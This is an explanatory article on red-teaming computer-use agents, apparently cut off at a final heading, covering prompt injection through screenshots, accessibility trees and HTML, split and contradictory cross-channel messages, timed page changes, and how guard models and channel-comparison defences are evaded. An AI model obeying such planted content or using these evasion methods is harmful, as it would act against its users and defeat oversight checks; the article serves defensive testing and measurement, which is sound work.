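# Red-teaming computer-use agents through several observation channels at once

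## What computer-use agents observe and how attackers reach it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a browser, a desktop or a phone. If a user asks it to find the cheapest 55-inch television on a shop's website, for example, it clicks, scrolls and types until it has an answer. As it works, it reads pages, messages and files that strangers wrote, and they can plant text meant for the agent rather than for people. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find such weaknesses before someone else uses them. It is more complicated for computer-use agents because many of them receive the same screen in several forms, such as a picture and a text list of its buttons, and hostile content can appear in one form but not the others.

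### The loop of observing, reasoning and acting

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual setup, in which the model never connects to the computer directly. A program that the developer runs sends the user's request to the model, which replies with one or more actions, such as a click at certain screen coordinates. The program performs them and returns the results, typically with a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies in plain text or the program reaches its limit on rounds. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop into eight stages, from perception to reflection, and notes that simple agents skip some of them. Three stages are enough to follow an attack, namely observing, reasoning and acting.

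An attacker enters at the observing step. Every result is added to the conversation that holds the user's request, and language models do not reliably distinguish the results from the request. The agent can also take several actions without observing their effects. Claude can request a click, some typing and a press of Enter in one batch, and it receives nothing new until the batch is over. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential steps to put the check before each action.

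### Observation channels

An observation channel is one form in which the environment reaches the agent. Six matter for testing:

- The screenshot, a picture of the whole screen or of the page area in a browser. Some developers overlay numbered boxes on buttons and fields, so that the model can pick a number instead of coordinates.
- The HTML, the code of the page, or a printout of the DOM, which is the browser's internal model of that page. It holds much that no visitor sees, such as link addresses and hidden elements.
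- The accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on a screen, which browsers and operating systems make for screen readers and other assistive software. An entry gives an element's role (heading, link, text box) and its name.
- The indexed element list, a shorter list of the things the agent can click or fill in, each with a number, a role and a label.
- File and tool text: documents the agent opens, the output of commands, and browser logs where the developer has switched them on. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents in professional software, also supplies the clipboard's contents and the titles of all open windows.
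- Notifications, which the operating system displays over whatever is open. They enter the next screenshot whether or not they concern the task, and some agents may also receive their text.

A browser produces both the rendered image and the accessibility tree from the DOM, so the two mostly agree. According to Anthropic's guide *Browser use tool*, however, the tree often has no useful entry for interfaces drawn on a canvas, embedded video, or elements inside frames supplied by other websites. Many advertisements arrive in such frames, so a hostile advertisement may be visible in the screenshot but missing from the tree. The tree can also contain content missing from the screenshot, because an agent can request entries outside the visible part of the page. On desktops, the tree depends on the application, and *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans several platforms, warns that the tree's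 data can be incomplete or unavailable.

### Agents with and without structured text

Some agents receive only screenshots and click by coordinates. Others receive structured text, with or without screenshots, and click by naming an entry in the text. Research papers label these groups inconsistently. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, reserve "computer-use agent" for the screenshot-only kind and call an agent that receives a screenshot plus an indexed list a "browser-use agent". In *VPI-Bench*, by Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), computer-use agents are those that control the whole machine, and browser-use agents control only a browser. Success rates for "computer-use agents" in different papers may therefore describe quite different software.

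Developers add structured text because it helps many models complete tasks. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,910 small tasks using web controls such as date pickers and filters. Three of its set-ups kept the surrounding software fixed and changed only what the model received and how it pointed at things. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but 48.9% with the screenshot alone. The stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone, at 83.8% against 81.5%, so the case for adding text weakens as models get better at reading images.

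Builders have chosen different observation channels. *OS-Omni* runs its experiments on screenshots only, because every platform can supply them and because agents are moving toward screenshot-only input. Playwright's *Snapshots*, the documentation for a tool that agents use to control a browser, describes using accessibility listings instead. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) also relies on the accessibility tree, partly because of cost and partly because the tester then knows that the injected text reaches the model exactly as written.

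Current commercial tools offer both screenshots and text-based views of a page. Anthropic's browser tool lets Claude request a page's tree, text or screenshot, and Anthropic recommends reading the tree first because it often costs less. OpenAI provides one toolset for screenshots with mouse and keyboard and another for page text and controls, and it recommends having GPT-6 Astra write code to operate the interface. With these tools, the model chooses what to observe at each step, so two runs of the same task can expose it to different channels. A tester therefore has to log what the model received, not only what it could have requested.

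### A shopping agent meets a pop-up

Suppose the agent looking for a 55-inch television opens the shop's page and a pop-up card appears. The card welcomes the visitor back, offers member prices to anyone who signs in, and has a single button labeled "Continue". The button links to a program file on an unrelated server. Zhang and colleagues built test pages on this pattern, using harmless files and local servers in place of hostile ones.

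| Channel | What it contains of the pop-up | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The card, its wording and a button reading "Continue" | The address behind the button |
| Accessibility tree | The wording as text, and an entry with the role "link" and the name "Continue" | The address, and the card's appearance |
| Indexed element list | One numbered entry for "Continue" | The address and the rest of the wording |
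| HTML | The wording, the styling and the address | The rendered picture |

The accessibility tree lists a link where the screenshot shows a button, because the page's author styled the link to look like a button. This mismatch is a small hint that clicking leads elsewhere, but it doesn't show the destination. A person could hover over the button and read the address at the edge of the browser window, but a screenshot of only the page area leaves that edge out.

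Whether the link's address appears only in the HTML depends on how the developer prints the tree. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* shows a format that puts a link's destination on a separate line within its entry. The sample listings from Anthropic and OpenAI give only a role, a name or label, and a reference for clicking. The example assumes a listing without addresses, so anyone who builds a test on it should print the agent's actual input to check that it contains none.

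Zhang and colleagues made pages in which wording and destination vary independently. The same card can lead to a download, a false sign-in form or a page requesting permissions, with no change in the screenshot. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% of 540 runs on a screenshot-only agent and 89.3% of 540 runs on an agent that also had an indexed list. The list held no addresses, so it could hardly have helped. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the figures should not be treated as estimates for the strongest current systems.

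### Injection and its carriers

Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the agent. The pop-up looks mild because its only instruction is to press a button, but the harm comes from the address.

A carrier is the place where hostile content sits, such as a comment, advertisement, email, chat message or shared file. Anthropic counts every webpage, embedded document, advertisement and loaded script as a possible vector. One carrier can feed several channels. Cao and colleagues used pop-ups, emails and chat messages whose text appears both on the screen and in the HTML, so a single planted message reaches agents that read pixels and agents that read code. If an advertisement is a single image containing text, that text appears only in the screenshot. Testers therefore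 cannot infer how many channels an attack used from the number of carriers. A joint attack, which places hostile content in two or more channels during a task, may need only one carrier.

### Attack success rate and attempt rate

Two fractions describe how an attack fares over a set of test runs:

attack success rate = runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved ÷ all runs

attempt rate = runs in which the agent tries to pursue that goal ÷ all runs

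If the pop-up leads to a fake sign-in form, an agent that clicks through and looks for the user's password has attempted the attack. If it submits the password, it has completed the attack. With the download, a single click counts as both an attempt and a completed attack.

Agents can attempt an attacker's goal far more often than they complete it. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran 864 test cases in a sandbox that combines copies of web platforms with a Linux desktop. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. For Operator, an OpenAI agent with built-in safety checks, the figures were 14.1% and 7.6%. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference largely to lack of skill, and their later runs support this. On 50 high-risk cases started from the beginning of the task, attacks succeeded in 50% of cases against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 83%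 against the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was 50% again for Claude Opus 4.6, but this time because the model recognised the injection in half the cases. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the next model may be skilled enough to complete the attack.

Published attack success rates also differ in what they count, so they mean little without the surface, the number of attempts and the safeguards in force. In their main experiment, Liao and colleagues tried each case three times and scored the attack as successful if any run succeeded. If each run had an independent 30% chance of success, that rule would yield a rate of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Repeated attempts matter outside the laboratory too. For Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface with safeguards off, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the two-hundredth. In a constrained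 coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports a rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios.

One such safeguard is a guard model, a separate model that checks the agent's observations or proposed actions for signs of attack. Anthropic's classifiers scan the page text and screenshots that its tools return. If they detect a possible attack, they steer Claude to check whether an instruction came from the user. Other guards compare each proposed click with the user's task before the agent makes it. A guard's observation channels may differ from the agent's. For example, a guard that receives only the screenshot and the proposed click can identify that the agent is about to press "Continue" but not what the button opens.

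### What the attacker can and cannot touch

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach, and what the system can trust. The usual threat model for computer-use agents treats the user's instruction, the agent's own software and the model behind it as trusted, and everything the agent observes as untrusted. Anthropic writes that "everything a page supplies is untrusted input". Cao and colleagues also assume that nobody is watching the screen, and that the attacker knows neither the user's request nor the agent's design and plants messages where agents are likely to pass.

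Even an agent that distrusts what it reads has to use some of it. Liao and colleagues chose tasks such as installing unfamiliar software from instructions in a forum, where the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's advice. The agent has to take facts and steps from the page but refuse new goals, and a skilful attacker presents the new goal as one of the steps.

Within this common model, attackers differ greatly in reach, and a commenter has the least. Liao and colleagues allow their attacker to write only where a site lets ordinary users enter text, namely forum comments, chat messages and shared files. This text normally appears in the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the HTML, but the commenter cannot rearrange the page around it. Such attacks can still be effective. Chat messages had the highest success rates of the three, and the paper suggests this may be because agents treat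 a direct message as more credible than a public comment.

An advertiser controls part of the page and the page that the ad leads to. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can display a pop-up through an advertising slot or an injected overlay, choose its wording and look, and control the page it leads to. Liao and colleagues exclude pop-ups as unrealistic, arguing that platforms police their own interfaces. Each assumption can hold for some sites. An outsider can't buy space on a forum that sells no advertising, while on a site that does sell it, the attacker's access depends on what the advertising network will accept.

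A site owner controls the entire DOM, including visible and hidden text, the labels that assistive software reads, link addresses, and the title on the browser tab. The owner can therefore make the channels conflict by putting one message in the screenshot and another in the tree. A seller on a large marketplace has similar but more limited control over a single shop page. Cao and colleagues count such pages among the places an attacker may control without breaking into anything.

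A malicious app on the user's own device can also change what the agent sees. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five open-source agents that operate Android phones from a connected computer. An app with permission to draw over other apps could add text that was too faint for a person to notice but still appeared in the agent's screenshot. An app with permission to write to shared storage could tamper with a saved screenshot before the agent read it. All five agents were vulnerable to at least six of the study's seven attacks. If the shopping agent ran on such a phone, the model could receive a false screenshot even if the shop's page, including its HTML, was clean.

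## What counts as an attack on several channels

An attack is joint if hostile content reaches two or more observation channels during one task. To apply this definition, a tester has to decide what counts as hostile and when content counts as having reached a channel.

Hostile content includes anything the attacker wrote or changed to serve the attack, even if it looks harmless by itself. The "Continue" button on the shop's pop-up would look harmless to most people, and so can half of a divided instruction. Content arrives when it enters the model's input. If the agent's software strips a hidden element out of the HTML before the model reads it, that element has not arrived on any channel.

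Testers therefore need to check that the attack's message arrives in each intended channel. *WARD* (2026), which presents a defence for web agents, describes one way to do this. Each test attack has a label stating whether its message should appear in the HTML, the screenshot or both. A validator model then looks for the message in the screenshot and in the HTML as the guard model receives it. It also rates how likely the message is to redirect an agent, on a scale from 1 to 4, so that weak messages aren't counted as attacks. Checking each channel matters most for agents that choose their own observations, because an attack planned for two channels may reach them through only one.

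### Hard cases

An attacker can make one edit to the DOM that puts new text in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Although the edit uses only one carrier, the attack is joint if the agent receives both channels. Against a screenshot-only agent, the same edit is a single-channel attack. Whether an attack is joint therefore depends on the agent and on what it observed in that run.

Two hostile comments on one page are two carriers, but an agent that sees only screenshots receives both through one channel. This attack can serve as an equal-exposure control, a test that repeats the message in one channel as often as the joint attack shows it across channels. If the agent also reads the tree, the attack is joint, though a single comment would have been enough. Two comments then produce four appearances if both are on-screen, or three if one is off-screen and appears only in the tree.

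A link address hidden behind a button, as in the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adds a channel only if the agent's input includes link addresses.

Alternative text is a description that a page's author attaches to an image for people who can't see it. The browser puts it in the accessibility tree and normally doesn't show it on the screen. A pop-up image with hostile wording and hostile alternative text is therefore one carrier with two messages, which a tester can change independently. It counts as a joint attack on any agent that receives both messages.

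*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested agents that received both the tree and a screenshot with numbered elements. Emptying the pop-up's alternative text cut the attack's success from 91.8% to 68.1% for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop tasks, and from 62.1% to 42.9% for GPT-4o on web tasks. These percentages are the share of steps with a pop-up present in which the agent clicked it. The clicks had no effect, so an agent could click repeatedly and one task could contribute many successes. The study also included a pop-up that was blank in both channels, but none with a blank image and hostile alternative text. It therefore shows that the text added to the image's effect, but not what the text would have achieved alone.

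### Four forms

Joint attacks differ in how the contents of the channels relate to each other, and each form tests something else in the agent.

| Form | On the shopping page | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same message in every channel | The pop-up's wording appears in both the picture and the tree | Whether the agent takes repetition for confirmation |
| Split message | The picture asks for an action, and the tree supplies its object | Whether the agent combines fragments, and whether its safeguards read them together |
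| Contradiction | The picture shows a harmless button where the tree lists something else | Which channel the agent follows when they conflict |
| Timed change | The button changes after the agent has looked and before it clicks | Whether anything checks the page again before the action |

### The same message in every channel

Agreement between a screenshot and an accessibility tree is weak evidence, because the browser produces both from the same DOM. An agent that treats them as independent sources will be too easy to mislead.

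Repetition can also work against the attacker by giving the model a second chance to recognise the attack. By default, Zhang, Yu and Yang's pop-ups repeated a summary of the user's request. When the researchers replaced the summary with a fake virus warning, the attack's success rate on desktop tasks fell only slightly for an agent that received only screenshots, from 93.3% to 90.0%. For the agent that also received the warning as text, it fell from 91.8% to 58.3% on desktop tasks and from 62.1% to 1.1% on web tasks. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training on text explains the difference, though they did not isolate the cause. Testers therefore can't assume that a joint attack is at least as strong as its strongest part.

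CrossInject is an early joint attack on image and text. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, tried it on two agents that wrote recipes from photos of ingredients and poems from photos of landscapes. Neither agent operated a screen. The attacker changed three inputs:

- a photo, whose pixels carried a faint trace of the attacker's goal
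- a document or webpage, which stated the goal as an instruction
- the user's command, to which the attacker added text that made the agent more compliant

The attack succeeded if the agent carried out an unrelated task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

A survey, *Agentic AI Security* (2025), gives CrossInject's gain over other attack methods as at least 30.1%, while Wang and colleagues report at least 26.4%. Wang and colleagues compared it with a plain instruction, an image-only attack and a text-only attack. The image-only attack scored zero in every setting. The 26.4% figure matches CrossInject's average lead, in percentage points, over the plain and text-only attacks when the instruction was on a webpage. Over the plain instruction alone, the lead was 17.4 points. Neither reported gain isolates the benefit of using several channels, because the rival methods also craft their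 images and text differently.

The paper's component tests come closer to that. They used the sentiment task, with the hostile instruction always present in a local document. Averaged over two agents and two models, the results were:

| Added to the hostile document | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% |
| Altered photo | 71% |
| Altered command | 72% |
| Both | 90% |

Each addition contributed roughly 20 points whether or not the other was present, so on average their effects were additive, with no sign that they amplified each other. If the user's command is trusted, as is usual for computer-use agents, the attacker has only the document and the photo, and the relevant comparison is 71% against 49%. These figures are approximate. Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 24.8 points from removing the altered command, but the rows of their table give 19.0.

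### A message split between channels

If a message is supposed to work only when its two parts are combined, the test has to show that neither part works alone. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) provide a suitable design in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, although they tested text-only systems and no screen channels. In their set-up, one model divides a user's request into pieces and sends each piece to another model. The attack consists of a key, which is a short string in the request, and a template, which is a hidden instruction inside one of the receiving models. It activates only if the piece containing the key reaches the model containing the template.

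The researchers ran four conditions, with these results for GPT-5 mini:

| Condition | Key present | Template present | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | No | 0% |
| Key only | Yes | No | 5% |
| Template only | No | Yes | 3% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 73% |

The clean condition measures how often the outcome occurs without an attack. The two partial conditions test whether the attack needs both parts of the message. If one part alone had succeeded in 70% of runs, the other would be unnecessary, and a defender could focus on one input. Here the parts alone account for at most 8 percentage points.

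The 73% success rate partly reflects delivery, because it comes from a setting in which the key strongly attracted its piece of the request to the compromised model. Without that attraction, success with both parts present was 22%. Among the smaller open models, the template alone activated Gemma-2B in 40% of runs and Mistral-7B in 50% in some optimised configurations, although Arif and colleagues describe activation from single parts as near zero. Activation meant that a reserved marker word appeared in the output, which is easy to score but involves no harm.

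To apply the design to a computer-use agent, a tester would put one half of the message in the screenshot and the other in the accessibility tree, then run the same four conditions. Neutral text of similar length should replace any missing half so that the page's layout stays the same. These conditions can show that the agent needs both halves, but the whole message might work just as well inside the screenshot. To test whether splitting the message across channels matters, the tester would need a fifth condition with both halves in one channel.

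Split messages test safeguards at least as much as they test agents. Arif and colleagues tried several guard models that inspect messages one at a time, and detection fell sharply once the researchers optimised where the parts went. A guard that reads only the screenshot has the same weakness, because the part it receives may contain nothing worth blocking.

### Channels that contradict each other

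When a site owner makes the screenshot and the accessibility tree conflict, the test is which one the agent follows. The agent may follow one when reasoning and the other when acting. For example, it can use the screenshot to decide what to press, then press it by naming an entry in the accessibility tree.

When two channels show the agent contradictory versions of a page, whether the attack is joint depends on who wrote each version. It is joint if the attacker wrote both, using the harmless one as cover. If the attacker falsified only the picture and left the page's code intact, the hostile content arrived through one channel, even though the agent received contradictory inputs. A test record should therefore note who wrote each version.

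Contradictions can turn an agent into a confused deputy, which in computer security is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into misusing it. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that misperceive the screen. The model uses the screenshot it received to choose click coordinates for element e₁, but on the real display a different element, e₂, is at those coordinates and receives the click. A visual confused deputy event is any case where e₁ ≠ e₂.

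Liu and colleagues list three causes. The agent may misjudge where a button is, with no attacker involved. Compromised software may alter the screenshot before the model receives it. Or the screen may change between the screenshot and the click. To demonstrate the second cause, they swapped the images of two buttons in a screenshot of a security team's dashboard. A click meant to acknowledge an alert instead opened a dialog for resetting credentials. The swap did not change the display, so by the definition above this was a single-channel attack that created a contradiction.

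Such an attack looks like an ordinary misclick, and misclicks are common. Liu and colleagues cite the OSWorld-MCP benchmark, in which 56.7% of actions missed their target, although newer models probably do better. A tester who counts every wrong click as a successful attack will overstate the danger, so the tester also needs runs without an attack to measure how often the agent misses anyway.

Their defence checks each click using a small picture of the click's target and the agent's written reasoning, neither of which is an observation channel in the usual sense. It blocks the click if either looks dangerous. A test on 20 cases shows why one is enough. The cases used neutral buttons such as "Send", which look the same whether the agent is sending a weekly report or stolen keys. The picture check caught none of the dangerous cases and the reasoning check caught all of them, so a rule that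 required both checks to flag a click would have caught none. These cases were few and artificial. On 260 real screenshots with simulated misclicks, the picture check alone caught 83.1%, and adding the reasoning check raised that to 87.4% with no more false alarms.

### Changes between observation and action

An agent acts on an observation of the page that is several seconds old, and the page may have changed since then. Security researchers call this weakness a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A strict reading of the definition of a joint attack excludes many changes timed to exploit this delay, because the hostile content appears after the agent has looked and may never enter its input before it acts. These changes still belong in a multi-channel test suite, because a defence that rechecks the page will detect only changes in the channels it rereads.

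Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu then changed the screen one second after the screenshot in several ways. Notifications in the corner and dialogs in the centre redirected no clicks. Three other changes did, with 45 trials behind each figure:

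| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus | Claude with a recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A hidden window rises over the target button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% | 0% |
| An invisible layer in the DOM intercepts the click | 100% | 91.1% | 100% | 97.8% |

Qwen's result was zero because it clicked slightly below the window, which Xu had placed where Claude tends to click. This doesn't show that Qwen was cautious, since an attacker who knew where Qwen tends to click could move the window.

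The recheck takes a new screenshot just before the click, compares it with the old one, and looks for suspicious new windows. With Claude, it stopped all 180 trials that involved a visible change, including the corner notifications and dialogs. It added less than a tenth of a second per action and raised no false alarms in 30 clean trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%. The invisible layer had no pixels to compare, so the recheck stopped only one trial in 45 against it, and that was because of an unrelated animation.

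Xu assumes an attacker who can already run code in the user's desktop session, perhaps through a malicious program or browser extension. This is far more access than a commenter or an advertiser has. The hidden-window and invisible-layer trials also used variants of a single checkout page. A 100% success rate therefore shows that the attack worked reliably in that set-up, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

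*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker who controls only a website. The paper tests ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real ones. In some cases the layout changed after the agent had looked at the page, as when a subscription prompt covered the link it meant to click. In others a value changed (a price rose from $500 to $700, above the user's $600 limit) or a one-time code expired.

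Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three withstood all five layout changes but failed the remaining nine cases. These three clicked by referring to page elements, so they still pressed the right button after it moved, but this didn't protect them when the price beside the button changed. One of the seven, Midscene, read structured text but clicked by coordinates, and it failed the layout cases as the screenshot agents did. How an agent clicked therefore predicted the layout failures better than which channels it read, and a test report should state both.

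Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that monitored the DOM and the page layout while the agent was planning, and cancelled the action if either changed. They tested one agent, running each case ten times and counting it as a failure if any run failed. The defence reduced failures from all 14 cases to none, while a warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the last check and the click. They acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent.

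Each of the two defences misses changes that the other can catch. Xu's screenshot comparison misses a change that exists only in the DOM, while a monitor inside the browser misses a window that another program opens over the browser. Xu proposed adding a DOM check but did not build one.

### What comparing channels can catch

Some defences compare channels and raise an alarm if they find a contradiction. For example, if the screenshot shows a cookie notice and the DOM identifies the same area as an advertisement, at least one of them is misleading.

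A defence that compares channels can't detect an attack that puts the same message in each of them. When a hostile comment appears word for word in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, the comparison correctly shows that the browser displayed the comment faithfully, but not whether the agent should obey it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on an agent that plans all its steps before it observes the screen and uses a separate model to read the screen. An attacker can't add steps to the plan but can mislead the reading model about where to click. One defence compared that model's answer with the DOM. It caught an advertisement posing as a cookie notice when the surrounding code still identified it as an advertisement, but failed with a type of advertisement that let the attacker change that code too. Asking a second model had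 a similar weakness, because the attacker had already made the pieces of evidence it relied on agree with each other. The agent already used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as an undefended one, and adding the second model raised that to 6.57 times.

A stricter comparison would not solve the problem, because the tree and the screenshot differ over off-screen items and some advertisements even on benign pages. A defence that flags every difference will stop ordinary work, and one that allows these differences lets an attacker hide half of a split message in them. Foerster and colleagues found the same trade-off with their checking models, which missed other kinds of attack when their instructions were narrow and flagged harmless tasks when they were broad. A defence against a message that is consistent across all channels has to compare it with something the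 attacker did not write, such as the user's original request.

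## When single-channel results fail to predict joint attacks

Most research on attacks against web agents has studied text injections and image attacks in isolation, as Liu, Li and colleagues point out in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (2026). Testing both together costs extra runs, and a developer who already has a success rate for each channel may doubt that the extra runs are worth it. The argument for them has three premises:

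- P1: The agent's decisions depend on more than one observation channel.
- P2: An attacker can put hostile content in several of those channels during one task.
- P3: The success rates of the single-channel attacks do not determine the success rate of the joint attack.

If all three hold, a tester who wants to know the joint rate has to measure it.

Many agents combine several observation channels because each channel lacks some information. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a safety benchmark for web agents, includes tasks built around these gaps, such as reading a chart that appears only in the screenshot or a 50-row table that only the accessibility tree lists in full. *Mind the Web* (2025) warns that combining such inputs also gives agents a broader attack surface.

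However, an agent may receive two channels without using both. Liu, Li and colleagues tested this with Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model that received a screenshot and an accessibility tree while it worked on small web tasks. They gave the agent invented personal data, and a second copy of the model edited the page to make the agent reveal the data. The same process produced the edits in every condition, and the conditions differed only in whether the hostile version reached the agent through the tree, the screenshot, or both. The agent leaked data in 24.1% of runs when only the tree was hostile and in 34.4% when only the screenshot was, so it was acting on both channels.

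P2 depends on the attacker. A single DOM edit normally reaches both the screenshot and the tree, so a commenter often attacks both without trying to. Attackers can also spread their content over several carriers. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack made of three ordinary-looking requests: an email adds a to-do item that changes the user's emergency contact, a chat message adds a payment to that contact, and a calendar note contains an instruction to work through the list. They report that such combined attacks are highly effective. However, their red-teaming system tuned each attack to its own goal, so the finding does not compare the same message in one place and in several.

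P3 is the premise that people dispute, and to test it one first has to say what the single-channel results predict.

### Three predictions

Let p be the attack success rate when only the text is hostile, and q the rate when only the picture is. Three predictions for the joint attack are:

larger single rate = max(p, q)

independence = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

capped sum = min(1, p + q)

They assume that an attack through each channel affects the agent as if the other channel were clean. The joint attack then succeeds exactly when at least one of the single-channel attacks would have succeeded. Its success rate is p + q − b, where p and q are the single-channel rates and b is the share of cases in which both attacks would have succeeded. b can't be calculated from p and q alone. If every case that falls to the weaker attack also falls to the stronger one, the joint rate equals the larger single-channel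 rate. If the attacks overlap as little as possible, the joint rate is p + q, capped at 1. If success through one channel is independent of success through the other, the joint rate lies between these two values.

The interaction is the measured joint rate minus one of these predictions. Its size and even its sign can depend on which prediction the tester chose. With p = 40% and q = 30%, the predictions are 40%, 58% and 70%. If the measured joint rate is 50%, the interaction is +10 points using the first prediction and −8 points using the second.

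Pharmacologists have argued for decades about how to tell whether two drugs do more together than their separate effects imply. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) describes a 1992 meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, which concluded that no single way of predicting the combined effect is best and that researchers should name the one they used. It also describes a tendency to favour whichever prediction is lowest, since that makes synergy easier to find. An agent tester who compares a joint attack's success rate only with the larger single-channel rate has made the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

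In two of three published experiments, the joint result was higher than every prediction. In the third, it was just above the lowest prediction. The first row below shows the split attack by Arif and colleagues, with GPT-5 mini. The second shows CrossInject, the attack on recipe and poetry agents, without its changes to the user's command.

| Experiment | First part alone | Second part alone | Larger single rate | Independence | Capped sum | Joint result |
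|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and template (Arif and colleagues) | 5% | 3% | 5% | 7.9% | 8% | 73% |
| Document and photo (Wang, Ying and colleagues) | 49% | 0% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 71% |
| Tree and screenshot (Liu, Li and colleagues) | 24.1% | 34.4% | 34.4% | 50.2% | 58.5% | 35.7% |

The 73% is far above all three predictions, but Arif and colleagues designed their attack to need both parts, so the result proves only that strong interaction is possible, not that it is common. CrossInject is closer to an ordinary attack, since the altered photo seems to do nothing by itself but adds 22 points to the hostile document's success rate. However, the zero in the CrossInject row comes from a rival image-only attack, because Wang, Ying and colleagues did not test their own photo without the document. Neither experiment involved an agent operating a screen.

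The agent in the third row did operate a browser, and there the joint attack was barely better than the screenshot attack alone. The gap of 1.3 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2. The joint rate is also well below what independent channels would produce. If each channel acted separately, b would have to be 22.8%, so the screenshot attack would also have succeeded in nearly all of the 24.1% of cases where the text attack succeeded. Alternatively, the second hostile channel may have helped the agent recognise the attack, as seems to have happened with the fake virus warning in the pop-up study by Zhang, Yu and Yang. Average rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

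### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The independence formula gives the wrong joint success rate when some tasks are easier to attack than others, even if the channels act independently within each task. Suppose that each single-channel attack succeeds in 90% of runs in half of the test cases and in 10% of runs in the other half. Both attacks average 50%, so the formula predicts a joint rate of 75%. Applied to each case separately, it gives 99% for the easy cases and 19% for the hard ones, which average 59%. A measured joint rate of 70% would look like interference between the channels if compared with 75%, although it is 11 points above the 59% expected from independent channels.

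In general, if pᵢ and qᵢ are the rates for case i:

average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) − covariance of pᵢ and qᵢ

If the same cases are easy to attack through both channels, the covariance is positive and the formula predicts too high a joint success rate. The covariance can also be negative. For example, if half of the cases put the hostile message below the visible part of the page and the other half put it in an image without alternative text, the tree attack works only in the first half and the screenshot attack only in the second. If an attack always succeeds when its message reaches the agent, each single-channel rate is 50% and the joint rate is 100%, even though the channels do not interact.

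Arun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling combination therapies in patient cohorts and cell cultures*, built a model of drug combinations around this correlation. A correlation of zero gives the independence formula, −1 gives the capped sum, and +1 gives roughly the larger single effect. When the correlation was free to vary, the model was compatible with results from 12 of 18 combinations in cancer trials without assuming any true synergy. Adjusting one number was enough to fit most of the results, which suggests that a joint average can prove little when nobody knows which cases overlap.

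Agent testers can reset an emulator and run the same case under every condition, whereas cancer researchers cannot return a patient to their original state between drugs. Each case should therefore start from the same saved state in four conditions: clean, hostile text only, hostile picture only, and both.

This pairing replaces the formula with a count. Take one run per condition. The share of cases in which at least one of the two single-channel runs succeeded is an unbiased estimate of the case-by-case independence prediction, whatever the mix of easy and hard cases. The interaction is then:

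(cases where only the joint run succeeded − cases where a single-channel run succeeded but the joint run failed) ÷ all cases

Both counts matter because agents behave somewhat differently from run to run, so some cases will fall on each side by luck. A researcher who reports only the first count will find an interaction even when the differences are only noise.

Repeated runs measure that noise. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that when one model is evaluated twice, the two results can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The equivalent here would be to run the text-only attack twice on every case and count how often the outcome changes.

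Repeating the same tasks does not replace testing a variety of them, though. Liu, Li and colleagues ran 125 tasks eight times per condition, and their standard errors of about 1.5 points match those expected from 1,000 independent runs. Runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the true errors are probably larger. According to *evalci*, standard errors that account for this similarity can be more than three times as large as those that don't. If the errors were tripled, the joint result would still be below the simple independence prediction, but the comparison with the screenshot alone would be even less informative.

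### Is the strongest single channel enough?

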